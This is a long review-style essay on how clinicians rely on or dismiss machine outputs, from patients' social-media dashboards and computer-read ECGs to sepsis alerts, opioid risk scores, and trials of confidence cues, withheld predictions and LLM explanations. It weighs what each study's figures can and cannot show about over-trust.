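Clinicians were looking at patients' messages and posts before either trial began. Hobbs, Monette and colleagues surveyed clinicians about this in *Incorporating Information From Electronic and Social Media* (2019), and McLean Hospital's *Survey Finds Most Clinicians Use Electronic Communication and Social Media* reports that most used such material in therapy. The American Psychiatric Association's *social media in the therapy session* distinguishes discussing this material with patients from clinicians' own internet searches about them, which have raised separate concerns.

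Even if most clinicians say in a survey that they use patients' digital information, they may use it rarely. A therapist who reads a patient's text messages twice a year can truthfully say that she uses them. When Owoyemi and colleagues tested their scale, clinicians had reviewed the patient's digital information in only 2 of the 89 sessions, while they had spoken to a relative or caregiver in 20.

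Material that a patient shows her therapist also differs from a machine indicator, which may reduce a message to a count or a label. In *Clinician Perspectives on Using Computational Mental Health Insights From Patients’ Social Media*, Yoo, Ernala and colleagues (2021) asked 15 psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers about a prototype that did this. The prototype was built with Facebook data from eight patients with mood disorders and showed the results beside questions from two standard clinical assessments. Next to a question about sleep, for example, clinicians saw how many times the patient had posted between midnight and 5 a.m. Next to questions about mood and suicidal thoughts, they saw how many posts the software had classified as signs of depression or suicidal thinking, but they could not read the posts.

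One psychiatrist said that she would probably trust the patient's report more than the Facebook data, because people post things for all kinds of reasons. If a patient denied suicidal thoughts but the software had flagged some of their posts, she would still ask about those posts. This seems a sensible way to use fallible data, since she would treat the flag only as a reason to ask.

Another psychiatrist warned that software might mistake a post about sad music for low mood. But she also said that patients often live in denial, and that the data could help her find out whether they had forgotten a symptom or hidden it. When a parent insisted that a patient had been doing badly for months and the patient disagreed, she thought Facebook could support the patient by showing that he had been going out. Slack and Barclay fear that digital data will be used against patients, but this is only some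 of what clinicians have in mind.

In that last example, the psychiatrist treated Facebook data as a record of how often the patient went out, but the prototype counted posts in which the patient had given a location or tagged other people. A patient could see friends every evening without mentioning it and appear to have stayed at home, or tag old friends from his bedroom and appear sociable. Even a clinician who is alert to one kind of error in the software can overlook another.

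The clinicians also worried that patients would post differently if they knew a clinician was watching. One added that she would most like to check the accounts of patients she did not trust, but that they were unlikely to give her permission. The Johns Hopkins team had a similar difficulty recruiting patients.

### Whether clinicians see phone data as objective

Nghiem, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Mental Health Clinicians’ Perceptions and Concerns*, interviewed 11 psychiatrists and a psychologist in the New York area about data that phones and wearables collect without effort from the patient. None seems to have sought such data routinely. They looked at it when patients brought it, and some doubted its quality. One did not know how sleep trackers compared with a sleep study, and another pointed out that step counts miss other kinds of exercise.

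These clinicians regarded data from devices as objective and patients' reports as subjective, the attitude that worries Slack and Barclay. But they thought the data were objective about behaviour and not necessarily about mental health, and several would not have put the data above the patient's account. A clinician who practised psychodynamic therapy said that what a patient felt could matter more than what had happened. Another asked how much an improvement in the wearable's data would matter to a patient who still felt awful.

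The second clinician also described the opposite case, in which the data look bad but the patient feels well. The clinician would then give the data less weight, unless the patient was manic. This exception is reasonable because people in a manic episode often feel very well, but the clinician has to know whether the patient is manic. If the clinician uses the wearable's data to decide that, they may dismiss a patient's report that she is fine because of the same data her report contradicts.

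An addiction psychiatrist described a disagreement that helped in treatment. A patient expected to sleep worse without marijuana, so the psychiatrist suggested measuring his sleep before and after he stopped. The data showed that he slept much better after stopping, "as I anticipated", the psychiatrist said. The patient could draw his own conclusion, which may well have helped him. But this was a single before-and-after comparison, and the psychiatrist had less reason to question a result he expected. If the tracker had shown worse sleep, the psychiatrist might have doubted its accuracy.

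### Trust that follows familiarity or endorsement

*Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a larger set of interviews, with 20 adolescents (most of whom had a psychiatric or developmental diagnosis), 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians and 20 developers. The interviews were about computer perception tools, which infer a person's state from sensors such as those in phones and wearables. Interviewees tended to trust an output if it matched what they already believed, or if a person or institution they trusted had endorsed the tool. One clinician said that patients asked questions about tools from Google or Amazon but none about a tool from the Department of Veterans Affairs.

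The researchers call agreement with existing beliefs a dominant factor in trust, but their counts do not clearly support this. Of the 20 clinicians, six mentioned agreement with their own beliefs or experience, eight mentioned agreement with other sources they trusted, seven mentioned evidence of accuracy and validation, and five mentioned good training data. The counts show how many clinicians raised each subject, not which would matter most to them if a well-tested tool contradicted their impression. One clinician who valued endorsement by respected colleagues said that it would help in addition to the evidence. The interviews show that trust can rest on familiarity or endorsement, but not that it usually rests on them more than on tested performance.

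Some of this trust is justified. A flag that fits everything else the psychiatrist knows about a patient is more likely to be right than one that fits none of it. A busy clinician who cannot evaluate software herself may be right to rely on a hospital that has evaluated it. But an endorsement is only as reliable as the testing behind it, and a respected colleague may like a tool simply because its output matches his own judgment.

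Trusting an output because it is familiar leads to both kinds of mistake. A psychiatrist who already suspects a relapse may accept a false alarm without asking about the ankle, and one who thinks the patient is well may dismiss a true alarm. The researchers also point out that these tools are supposed to find patterns people miss. If clinicians believe a tool only when it confirms what they already think, it will make them more confident but do little else for them.

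Most experiments would miss that unearned confidence because they measure how often clinicians switch to wrong advice. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the switching rates left out the 5 in which the clinician and the tool were both wrong. Yet a clinician whose wrong judgment matches the software's output may stop looking for the evidence that would have corrected her. To detect this, a dashboard trial would have to include wrong statements that match the clinician's first impression, and record whether she became more confident or asked fewer questions.

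The same research project produced *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care* (2026), which adds 21 scholars of ethics, law, policy and philosophy. The interviews took place in the same months of 2023 and included the same kinds of participants, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. Clinicians and scholars warned that colleagues might accept the software's suggestions uncritically and lose the habit of examining the data. Participants also feared that clinicians would give an algorithm's inference more weight than the patient's account.

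In the two groups most directly affected, 18 of the 20 caregivers raised concerns about some kind of harm to patients, compared with four of the 20 adolescents. The adolescents may have been less worried, or they may have found it harder to imagine how an unfamiliar technology could go wrong.

To deal with disagreements, the researchers propose that patient and clinician agree on a "personalized road map" before monitoring starts. The plan would specify which data to collect, what result should prompt action, and what to do if the software and the patient disagree. For instance, the psychiatrist and her patient might agree that if the patient stayed home for a week, the psychiatrist would call to ask about injuries before considering the dose. The idea is attractive because patient and clinician would settle the procedure while the patient is well and nobody has reason to doubt her. The researchers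 have not tested whether clinicians would follow such a plan once an alarm went off.

### Why stated caution does not predict behaviour

Some of these clinicians said that digital data should support their judgement, not replace it. They probably meant it, but they were describing a general policy. A psychiatrist can believe that she should trust patients more than their phone data and still make an exception for a patient who has relapsed before, seemed evasive, or arrived late on a busy afternoon. She may make such exceptions often without deciding to change her policy.

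Interviews also lack the conditions that make over-trust likely. Yoo and colleagues asked clinicians to explore the prototype and comment on it aloud, so the clinicians were looking for its weaknesses. During an appointment, their attention would be on the patient, the notes and the time. Clinicians also know they are expected to say that they put the patient first, which may influence what they tell an interviewer.

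People may also be unaware of how much a machine has influenced them. In the experiment by Ryan and colleagues, many more physicians changed their decisions after an AI recommended treatment than said they would have decided differently without the recommendation. Asking more clinicians, or asking them more carefully, would not solve this problem, because people cannot report an influence they have not noticed.

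Clinicians' stated enthusiasm for dashboards is also a poor guide to how they will use them. The clinicians at Johns Hopkins had volunteered to receive dashboards, but they discussed their patients' digital activity at only about one visit in eight. Researchers in the next trial could ask clinicians beforehand how they would handle a conflict between a patient's account and the dashboard data, then compare each clinician's answer with what she does when one occurs.

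## What happens in routine care

Dashboards of phone data are still experimental, but hospitals have used other machine indicators for decades, and their records show what clinicians did when those indicators were wrong. Because researchers did not plant these errors, they have to find them afterwards, establish the patient's actual condition, and work out whether the clinician could have known it.

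### Computer-read electrocardiograms

Electrocardiograms suit this kind of research because the tracing stays on file and an expert can read it again years later. Most modern machines print a suggested diagnosis with the tracing, which a physician should then check. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) re-read tracings from 1,085 patients whom a computer had labelled as having atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The label was wrong for 382 of them.

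The physician who had ordered the test failed to correct the error for 92 of the 382 patients (24%). Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including drugs to control heart rhythm and anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Ninety had unnecessary tests, and 43 received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation because of the wrong reading.

The 92 uncorrected readings look like over-trust, because the physicians had the tracings that contradicted the computer in front of them. But some physicians might have misread the tracings even without the computer's diagnosis, and the study does not show who examined the tracings and who simply accepted the printed diagnosis.

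Family doctors corrected a smaller share of errors. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, studied 988 patients in Swedish primary care. A computer had labelled their ECGs as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm that calls for the same anticoagulants. Experts found 89 wrong labels. The doctor's own interpretation was on record for 77 of these, and in 36 (47%) the doctor had accepted the wrong label. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need. None had a major bleed, and five later received the correct diagnosis.

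In nine cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, and the error was caught every time. Doctors who didn't consult one caught 32 of 68 errors. Physicians in hospitals did better. They corrected 76% of wrong labels in Bogun and colleagues' study and 85% in a Korean study by Bae, Lee and colleagues, *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences* (2012).

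Some of the Swedish doctors' reliance was reasonable. The labels were right for 91% of patients, and Lindow and colleagues note that several of the false ones were hard to detect. A doctor who seldom reads difficult tracings may do better accepting the label than overruling it. But the label "atrial flutter" was wrong in 27 of 80 cases, compared with 62 of 908 for "atrial fibrillation". A doctor who knew this would have good reason to ask a cardiologist about every flutter label.

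A randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, described by Lindow and colleagues, gives a rough idea of how many of the 36 accepted errors the computer caused. Medical residents read tracings with and without a computer's interpretation. When the computer had misread a tracing, they were wrong 52% of the time if they saw its interpretation and 43% if they did not. On those figures, the computer would have caused about a sixth of the errors, or 6 of the 36. The true number is probably higher, because a doctor reading alone could make any of several mistakes, and in all 36 cases the doctor made the same mistake as the computer.

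Both studies started from tracings with a positive label, so they could not detect omission errors. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, from a Japanese task force, reports several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for many years because a machine had labelled their rhythm normal. In another case, a 71-year-old man had clear signs of atrial fibrillation at a local check-up, but the machine printed a different diagnosis and he was told to come back in a year.

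Lindow and colleagues also did not look for cases where doctors rejected a correct label. If doctors had wrongly overruled 5% of the 899 correct labels, that would be 45 patients, more than the 36 whose wrong labels they accepted.

### Mammography

In 1998, regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and its use spread through American clinics. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared clinics that adopted it with clinics that did not. After adoption, radiologists recalled more healthy women and ordered about a fifth more biopsies, without clearly finding more cancers. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without. These radiologists detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it.

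Cancer diagnoses in the following year were a fairly independent standard, and each radiologist served as their own comparison. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at areas that the software had not marked, which would be an omission error. But the mammograms were not randomly assigned, so the two sets of women may have differed, and the records do not show where a radiologist looked.

Newer software has done much better. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Wrongly trusting the AI to rule out cancer should increase the number of cancers that appear between screening rounds. That rate was no higher with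 AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), and the difference could be due to chance.

That result makes a large increase in omission errors unlikely, but it is a net effect, so radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI rated the image as low risk.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical record software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before outside researchers had adequately tested it. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked its scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

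At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, two thirds of the total. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients. The other 183 had not received them in time, so a clinician would have had to respond to about 38 flags to find one patient whose treatment was late.

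Figures like these lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop responding to alerts because so many are false or unnecessary. Ignoring an alert is not always under-reliance. With this model, the probability of sepsis was about 7% before an alert and 12% after one, which might justify a look at the patient but hardly a course of antibiotics. A nurse who dismisses the alert after seeing the patient has used it sensibly, but the log may look the same if she dismisses it unread and risks missing one of the 183.

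In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the arrival of COVID-19 patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. Responding to an accurate alert can therefore take a nurse away from a patient in greater need.

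The model's accuracy also depends on what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's own analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's decision to order them.

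Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. At thresholds low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was only 13% to 26%. There were 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

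The 2026 study counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient also showed signs of organ failure. If a false alarm prompted a doctor to order both for a patient whose kidneys were failing for another reason, the study would record a correct prediction. It would not count a patient with untreated sepsis as a case.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals began using the new model. This is only partly reassuring, because alerts from the old model could have inflated the earlier rates in the same way. They also tested the scores against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, and the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The model was therefore not just repeating suspicions that clinicians had already acted on, but its alerts could still have prompted the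 orders that followed.

### Overdose risk scores

American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. A commercial product called NarxCare uses these data to give each patient an overdose risk score from 0 to 999, which doctors and pharmacists can see. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found three public studies of how well the score predicted opioid-related outcomes, covering some patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive, about as good as simpler lists of warning signs. Nobody had tested whether using it helped or harmed patients.

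The maker's conflicting guidance makes it harder to define over-trust in the score. The maker markets the score as only for raising awareness, but its user guides recommend specific actions for particular ranges. A doctor who changes a prescription because of a high score would be following the user guide but using the score for more than its marketed purpose.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs evaluated its own tool, STORM, more thoroughly. STORM directs staff to review high-risk patients' cases and suggests ways to reduce their risk. The randomised evaluations measured patients' health as well as changes in their care. They can show whether the whole programme helps patients, but not how often clinicians believed a wrong score.

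In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild NarxCare's score from its published description, using California's prescription database and a set of insurance claims. Their models had positive predictive values of 1% to 32%, compared with the 75% that NarxCare reports.

Part of this gap may come from how common the outcome was in each sample. A flag that triples the odds of an outcome has a positive predictive value of 75% if half the patients have it, but about 3% if only 1% do, as in the Californian data. The Californian models also predicted a different outcome, which was who would receive medication for opioid addiction, while NarxCare's predicts fatal overdoses. Wang and colleagues accept that their result does not prove the real NarxCare score wrong, but they object that independent researchers cannot find out why the figures differ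 because key parts of NarxCare's model are secret.

Journalists have described patients who believe the score kept them from getting treatment. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reports on a 34-year-old woman with chronic pain who is convinced that it counted against her. She had been refused the same painkiller before, but nobody had mentioned a score, so she cannot know which refusals it caused, if any.

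Another case gives a stronger reason to suspect over-trust. A later article in the AI Incident Database recalls a patient whom its author interviewed for Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021). She said that a hospital had stopped her opioids and that her gynaecologist had then dismissed her because of a high score. The score seems to have been high because prescriptions for her two dogs were under her name, which made her look like someone collecting drugs from several doctors. A clinician could have found this out by asking her.

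Even here, the score may not have been the only cause. A doctor who saw the dogs' prescriptions in the database without a score might have drawn the same conclusion, and McElfresh and colleagues note that some doctors use the prescription data alone to justify refusing treatment. Reporters also rarely hear from patients whose doctor saw a high score, asked about it and prescribed as usual. These accounts show that serious harm is plausible, but they don't show how common it is.

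Caution can also be dangerous. The same article describes a man with a high score whose pharmacies repeatedly rejected his prescription for addiction medication, the only kind of treatment proven to reduce overdose risk.

A low score can mislead as well. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* reports on a test of a different opioid risk score, made by Epic. Of 2,362 patients who overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid addiction, the score had flagged only 185 as high risk, so a doctor who was reassured by the lack of a flag would have been wrong about the other 2,177.

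### Suicide risk alerts

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians respond to a suicide risk alert. The trial took place in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which did not screen every patient for suicide risk. When a patient checked in, a model used their medical record to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If it was at least 2%, the researchers randomly assigned the visit to either a pop-up alert that interrupted the clinician or a line in the patient summary reading "elevated suicide risk score".

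Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk at 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and at 12 of 307 with the passive alert (4%). The form of the alert made a large difference, even though the model and the average risk were almost the same.

Clinicians responded to the pop-up by choosing to screen at 121 visits, but only 63 of those visits had a documented assessment. At the other 58, they may have screened the patient without documenting it, or they may have clicked the button to close the window. A hospital that counted clicks would therefore count about twice as many screenings as its notes could confirm.

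Clinicians did not screen at 58% of visits with the pop-up and 96% with the passive alert. Many may never have noticed the passive alert, and some who dismissed the pop-up may have had information about the patient that the model lacked. These rates therefore do not establish under-reliance, even though asking a patient about suicide takes little time compared with the harm it might prevent. Clinicians left written comments for only 40 visits, and in four of those they said that the alert was inappropriate for the patient.

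The patients' outcomes do not show whether the clinicians who ignored the alerts were wrong. The average predicted risk was just over 3%, so about 20 suicide attempts would have followed the 596 visits if the predictions were accurate. The researchers found none. Screening cannot explain this, because about half of the expected attempts would have followed visits with the passive alert, where clinicians hardly screened anyone. The model may have overestimated the risk in these clinics, or patients may have gone to other hospitals after an attempt.

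A clinician who screens a patient after an alert is seeking more information before deciding what to do, which is not over-trust. The danger is that clinicians will stop asking about suicide when there is no alert, because the software already seems to be screening for it. The trial compared only patients above the 2% threshold, so it could not detect this.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use AI for long enough may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, because endoscopists often use software that highlights possible polyps on screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which the software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* notes that more recent studies of routine practice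 have cast doubt on this benefit.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. Endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The comparison included about 1,400 colonoscopies, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

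That result is worrying, but it comes from comparing two periods, and the patients or the workload may have changed between them. Endoscopists could also have kept their skill but paid less attention, even in procedures without the software, because they had grown used to it catching what they missed. A reminder might correct that kind of complacency, while a real loss of skill would need practice.

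AI could affect beginners differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), endoscopists who had trained with the software later performed better without it than those who had never trained with it. The study compared only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily account for the result. But novices could plausibly learn to recognise polyps from software that keeps marking them, while experts have less to learn and may begin to search less carefully.

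### LLM advice in live clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested an LLM adviser in ordinary consultations. The adviser checks the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal based on the severity of any problem it detects. Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the adviser over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the adviser made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

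If clinicians had often followed harmful advice without gaining much from good advice, errors should have increased. The result is therefore encouraging, but like MASAI's, it is a net effect. The reviewers worked from written records, and advice that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make the care look better than it was. OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study.

Clinicians in Nairobi also ignored advice at first, leaving many red signals unresolved, and Penda had to coach them to respond. In the trial described earlier, physicians' notes hardly differed with and without a chatbot's assessment, so those physicians may also have made little use of it.

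Penda's design is useful for research on over-trust because the adviser comments on what the clinician has already entered. The software could save each entry before and after the comment, and reviewers who did not know which version came first could count how often a clinician replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

### Safety reports

Manufacturers, hospitals and patients can report problems with medical devices to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Most concerned problems with the device itself, often with the data it received, such as a poor-quality image. Only about 7% concerned problems with how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm.

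The 7% probably understates the share of problems that come from use. A technician will notice a scanner that produces a blurred image, but a doctor who accepts a wrong result may never learn that it was wrong. If she finds out, she may blame her own judgement and see no reason to report a device that worked as designed. The higher rate of harm may also partly reflect selective reporting, since people are more likely to report a mistake in use if somebody was hurt.

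Reports also lack a denominator, such as the number of times each device was used. Two hundred reports about one device and ten about another could mean that the first is more dangerous, that twenty times as many hospitals use it, or that its manufacturer is more conscientious about reporting. Reports can help identify how things go wrong, as with the dogs' prescriptions, but not how often clinicians over-trust a device.

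### Recovering the clinician's first judgement

Over-trust is hard to study from most hospital records because clinicians write their notes after seeing the score, so there is no record of what they thought before it. Hospitals can partly get round this by running a model silently, calculating scores without showing them to anyone. Walsh and colleagues did this before their trial to check that the model worked. A hospital could also use the silent period to record what clinicians do for high-scoring patients without alerts, then see what changes when the alerts begin. It would have to do this before clinicians came to depend on the model. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both sepsis models silently for their 2026 study, but the hospitals already needed the models for patient care.

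Researchers can also estimate an alert's effect by comparing patients just above and just below its threshold. A patient with a predicted suicide risk of 1.9% is almost identical to one with 2.1%, but only the second triggers an alert. If clinicians admit many more patients just above the threshold than just below it, the alert is probably the reason.

Neither method shows whether the extra admissions were mistakes. To find out, someone who has not seen the scores would have to assess a random sample of the patients. The sample should include patients with correct alerts, to find any that clinicians wrongly dismissed, and patients with no alert, because omission errors leave no entry in the alert log.

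## Experiments on ways to reduce over-trust

A safeguard against over-trust should make clinicians reject more wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice. Whether it seems to work in a trial can depend on how much of the advice in that trial was wrong.

In the earlier example of 100 cases, the clinician switched to the tool's answer in 60% of disagreements, which corrected nine errors and created six. Suppose a warning makes her half as likely to switch, whether the tool is right or wrong. She keeps three more correct answers but misses four or five corrections, so her accuracy falls from 83% to about 81.5%. Suppose researchers then test the same warning with a tool that is right in only 10 of the 25 disagreements. Switching now loses more correct answers than it gains, so the warning raises her accuracy by 1.5 points. The warning would appear to succeed in the experiment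 with more wrong advice, although in both cases it only made her less willing to change her mind.

### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

Unlike a general reminder that software makes mistakes, a confidence signal for each recommendation might help clinicians decide which advice to check. In a 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues tested a general accuracy figure and a case-by-case signal together. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to the trial's registration, physicians needed at least 10 hours of instruction in using an LLM to take part.

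Some randomly chosen physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Beside each recommendation they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers derived from the average of three LLMs from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group an answer came from scored these physicians 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

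The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so it does not show whether the cues also made physicians reject correct advice. If the cues had no effect on the three sound vignettes, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If they lowered scores on the sound vignettes by 5 points, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 20. In that case, the cues would do more harm than good with any tool whose advice was wrong less than about a fifth of the time, and a hospital would hope for an error rate below that in any tool it bought.

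The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a single benchmark figure gives no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. A high figure could even have encouraged physicians to trust recommendations that the researchers had altered.

A physician who simply followed the traffic light would score well whenever it was right, but she would just be deferring to the three other LLMs behind it instead of to ChatGPT. To test for this, researchers would need to show some physicians a green light beside a wrong recommendation and a red light beside a correct one.

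Planted errors may also be easier for other LLMs to catch than real ones, because none of those LLMs made them. Suppose each of three LLMs misses 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss the same error less than 1% of the time, but if they always miss the same errors, this will happen 20% of the time. LLMs trained on similar medical texts probably miss some of the same errors. All three may also approve a summary that repeats an error in the patient's record, such as a copied diagnosis.

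### Withholding predictions

A hospital can also hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, a method called selective prediction. Researchers have mostly tested it in simulations that combine decisions that people and software made separately. These simulations assume that a clinician who knows the software has withheld a prediction will decide as she would without the software.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. Each clinician reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could need any combination of these treatments, or none.

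Clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of an AI's predictions. The other 134 saw only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. To imitate an imperfect system, they also hid a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. The results below cover only treatment decisions where the researchers had chosen to hide the AI's prediction from the second group.

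| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Treated when treatment was not needed | Not treated when treatment was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction, nearly always wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI had withheld its prediction | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. With the predictions hidden, clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. The rate was about the same when they were shown the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment.

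Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. They had all ticked a box to confirm that the AI might or might not have detected the condition in such cases, but some may have forgotten or misunderstood this. Alternatively, they may have thought more readily of the conditions that still had predictions. The psychiatrist could make the same mistake if her dashboard showed normal sleep and "no estimate" for mood. If she then skipped her questions about mood, the safeguard would have caused an omission error.

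Every clinician did the cases without AI first, which weakens the comparison with unaided work. Clinicians might have missed more in the later cases because they were tired or hurrying, although the whole survey took only about 20 minutes. The two AI groups were randomised, but the published significance tests compare each group with unaided work, not with the other group. The 5-point advantage of hiding predictions over showing them is therefore less certain than it looks.

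Experience with decision support may reduce over-trust. Among the 78 clinicians who had used it before, the rate of missed treatment was only 2 points higher with hidden predictions than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the 181 who had not. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

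In a hospital, nobody knows the correct diagnosis in advance, so software would have to use its own uncertainty to decide which predictions to hide. It would still show its confident mistakes and would probably hide more correct advice than was hidden in the experiment. The experiment therefore tested clinicians under almost perfect hiding of wrong predictions, and they still did no better than they had without AI.

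### Explanations that readers can and cannot check

An explanation is meant to give the reader something to check. In the 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, highlighted areas on an image did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, but explanations in words might be easier to judge. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025 preprint; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin condition. Participants saw the prediction and its confidence either alone or with a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from an LLM.

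In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of them correctly. When it was right, its prediction raised people's accuracy by 8.6 points on its own and by 13.4 points with a written explanation. When it was wrong, its prediction lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on its own and by 21.1 points with an explanation. The explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so they did not help people tell good advice from bad.

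Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was usually right, but the overall differences between formats were not significant. If these figures are accurate, written explanations would help the public more than bare predictions whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But that calculation treats all errors alike, and mistaking a melanoma for a mole is far worse than the reverse.

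The LLM rarely invented features absent from the photograph. More often it interpreted ambiguous features as textbook signs of melanoma. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation said that the mole's two halves did not match. A layperson could look at the mole, see some asymmetry, and feel she had checked the reasoning. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the same research, adds that vague or generic explanations were more convincing to non-experts.

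This matters to clinicians too, because patients use these tools. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes patients who arrive at an appointment convinced of an AI's diagnosis. If such a patient says she is sure her depression is returning, the psychiatrist needs to ask whether she noticed the change herself or a chatbot suggested it. Otherwise the psychiatrist may mistake the chatbot's opinion for the patient's own observation.

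In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely diagnosis for 12 images of skin conditions. Their accuracy was 11.5% without AI and 21.5 points higher with it. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the clinicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgment much more than the public did.

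That resistance is hard to judge because the physicians' starting accuracy was low. Each of the 153 physicians saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, about 380 in total. Even if all of them had answered first without AI, and had been as accurate on these images as on the rest, only about 44 of those answers would have been correct, so wrong advice had very few correct answers to overturn. A physician might also have replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, which would be deference but would not change her score.

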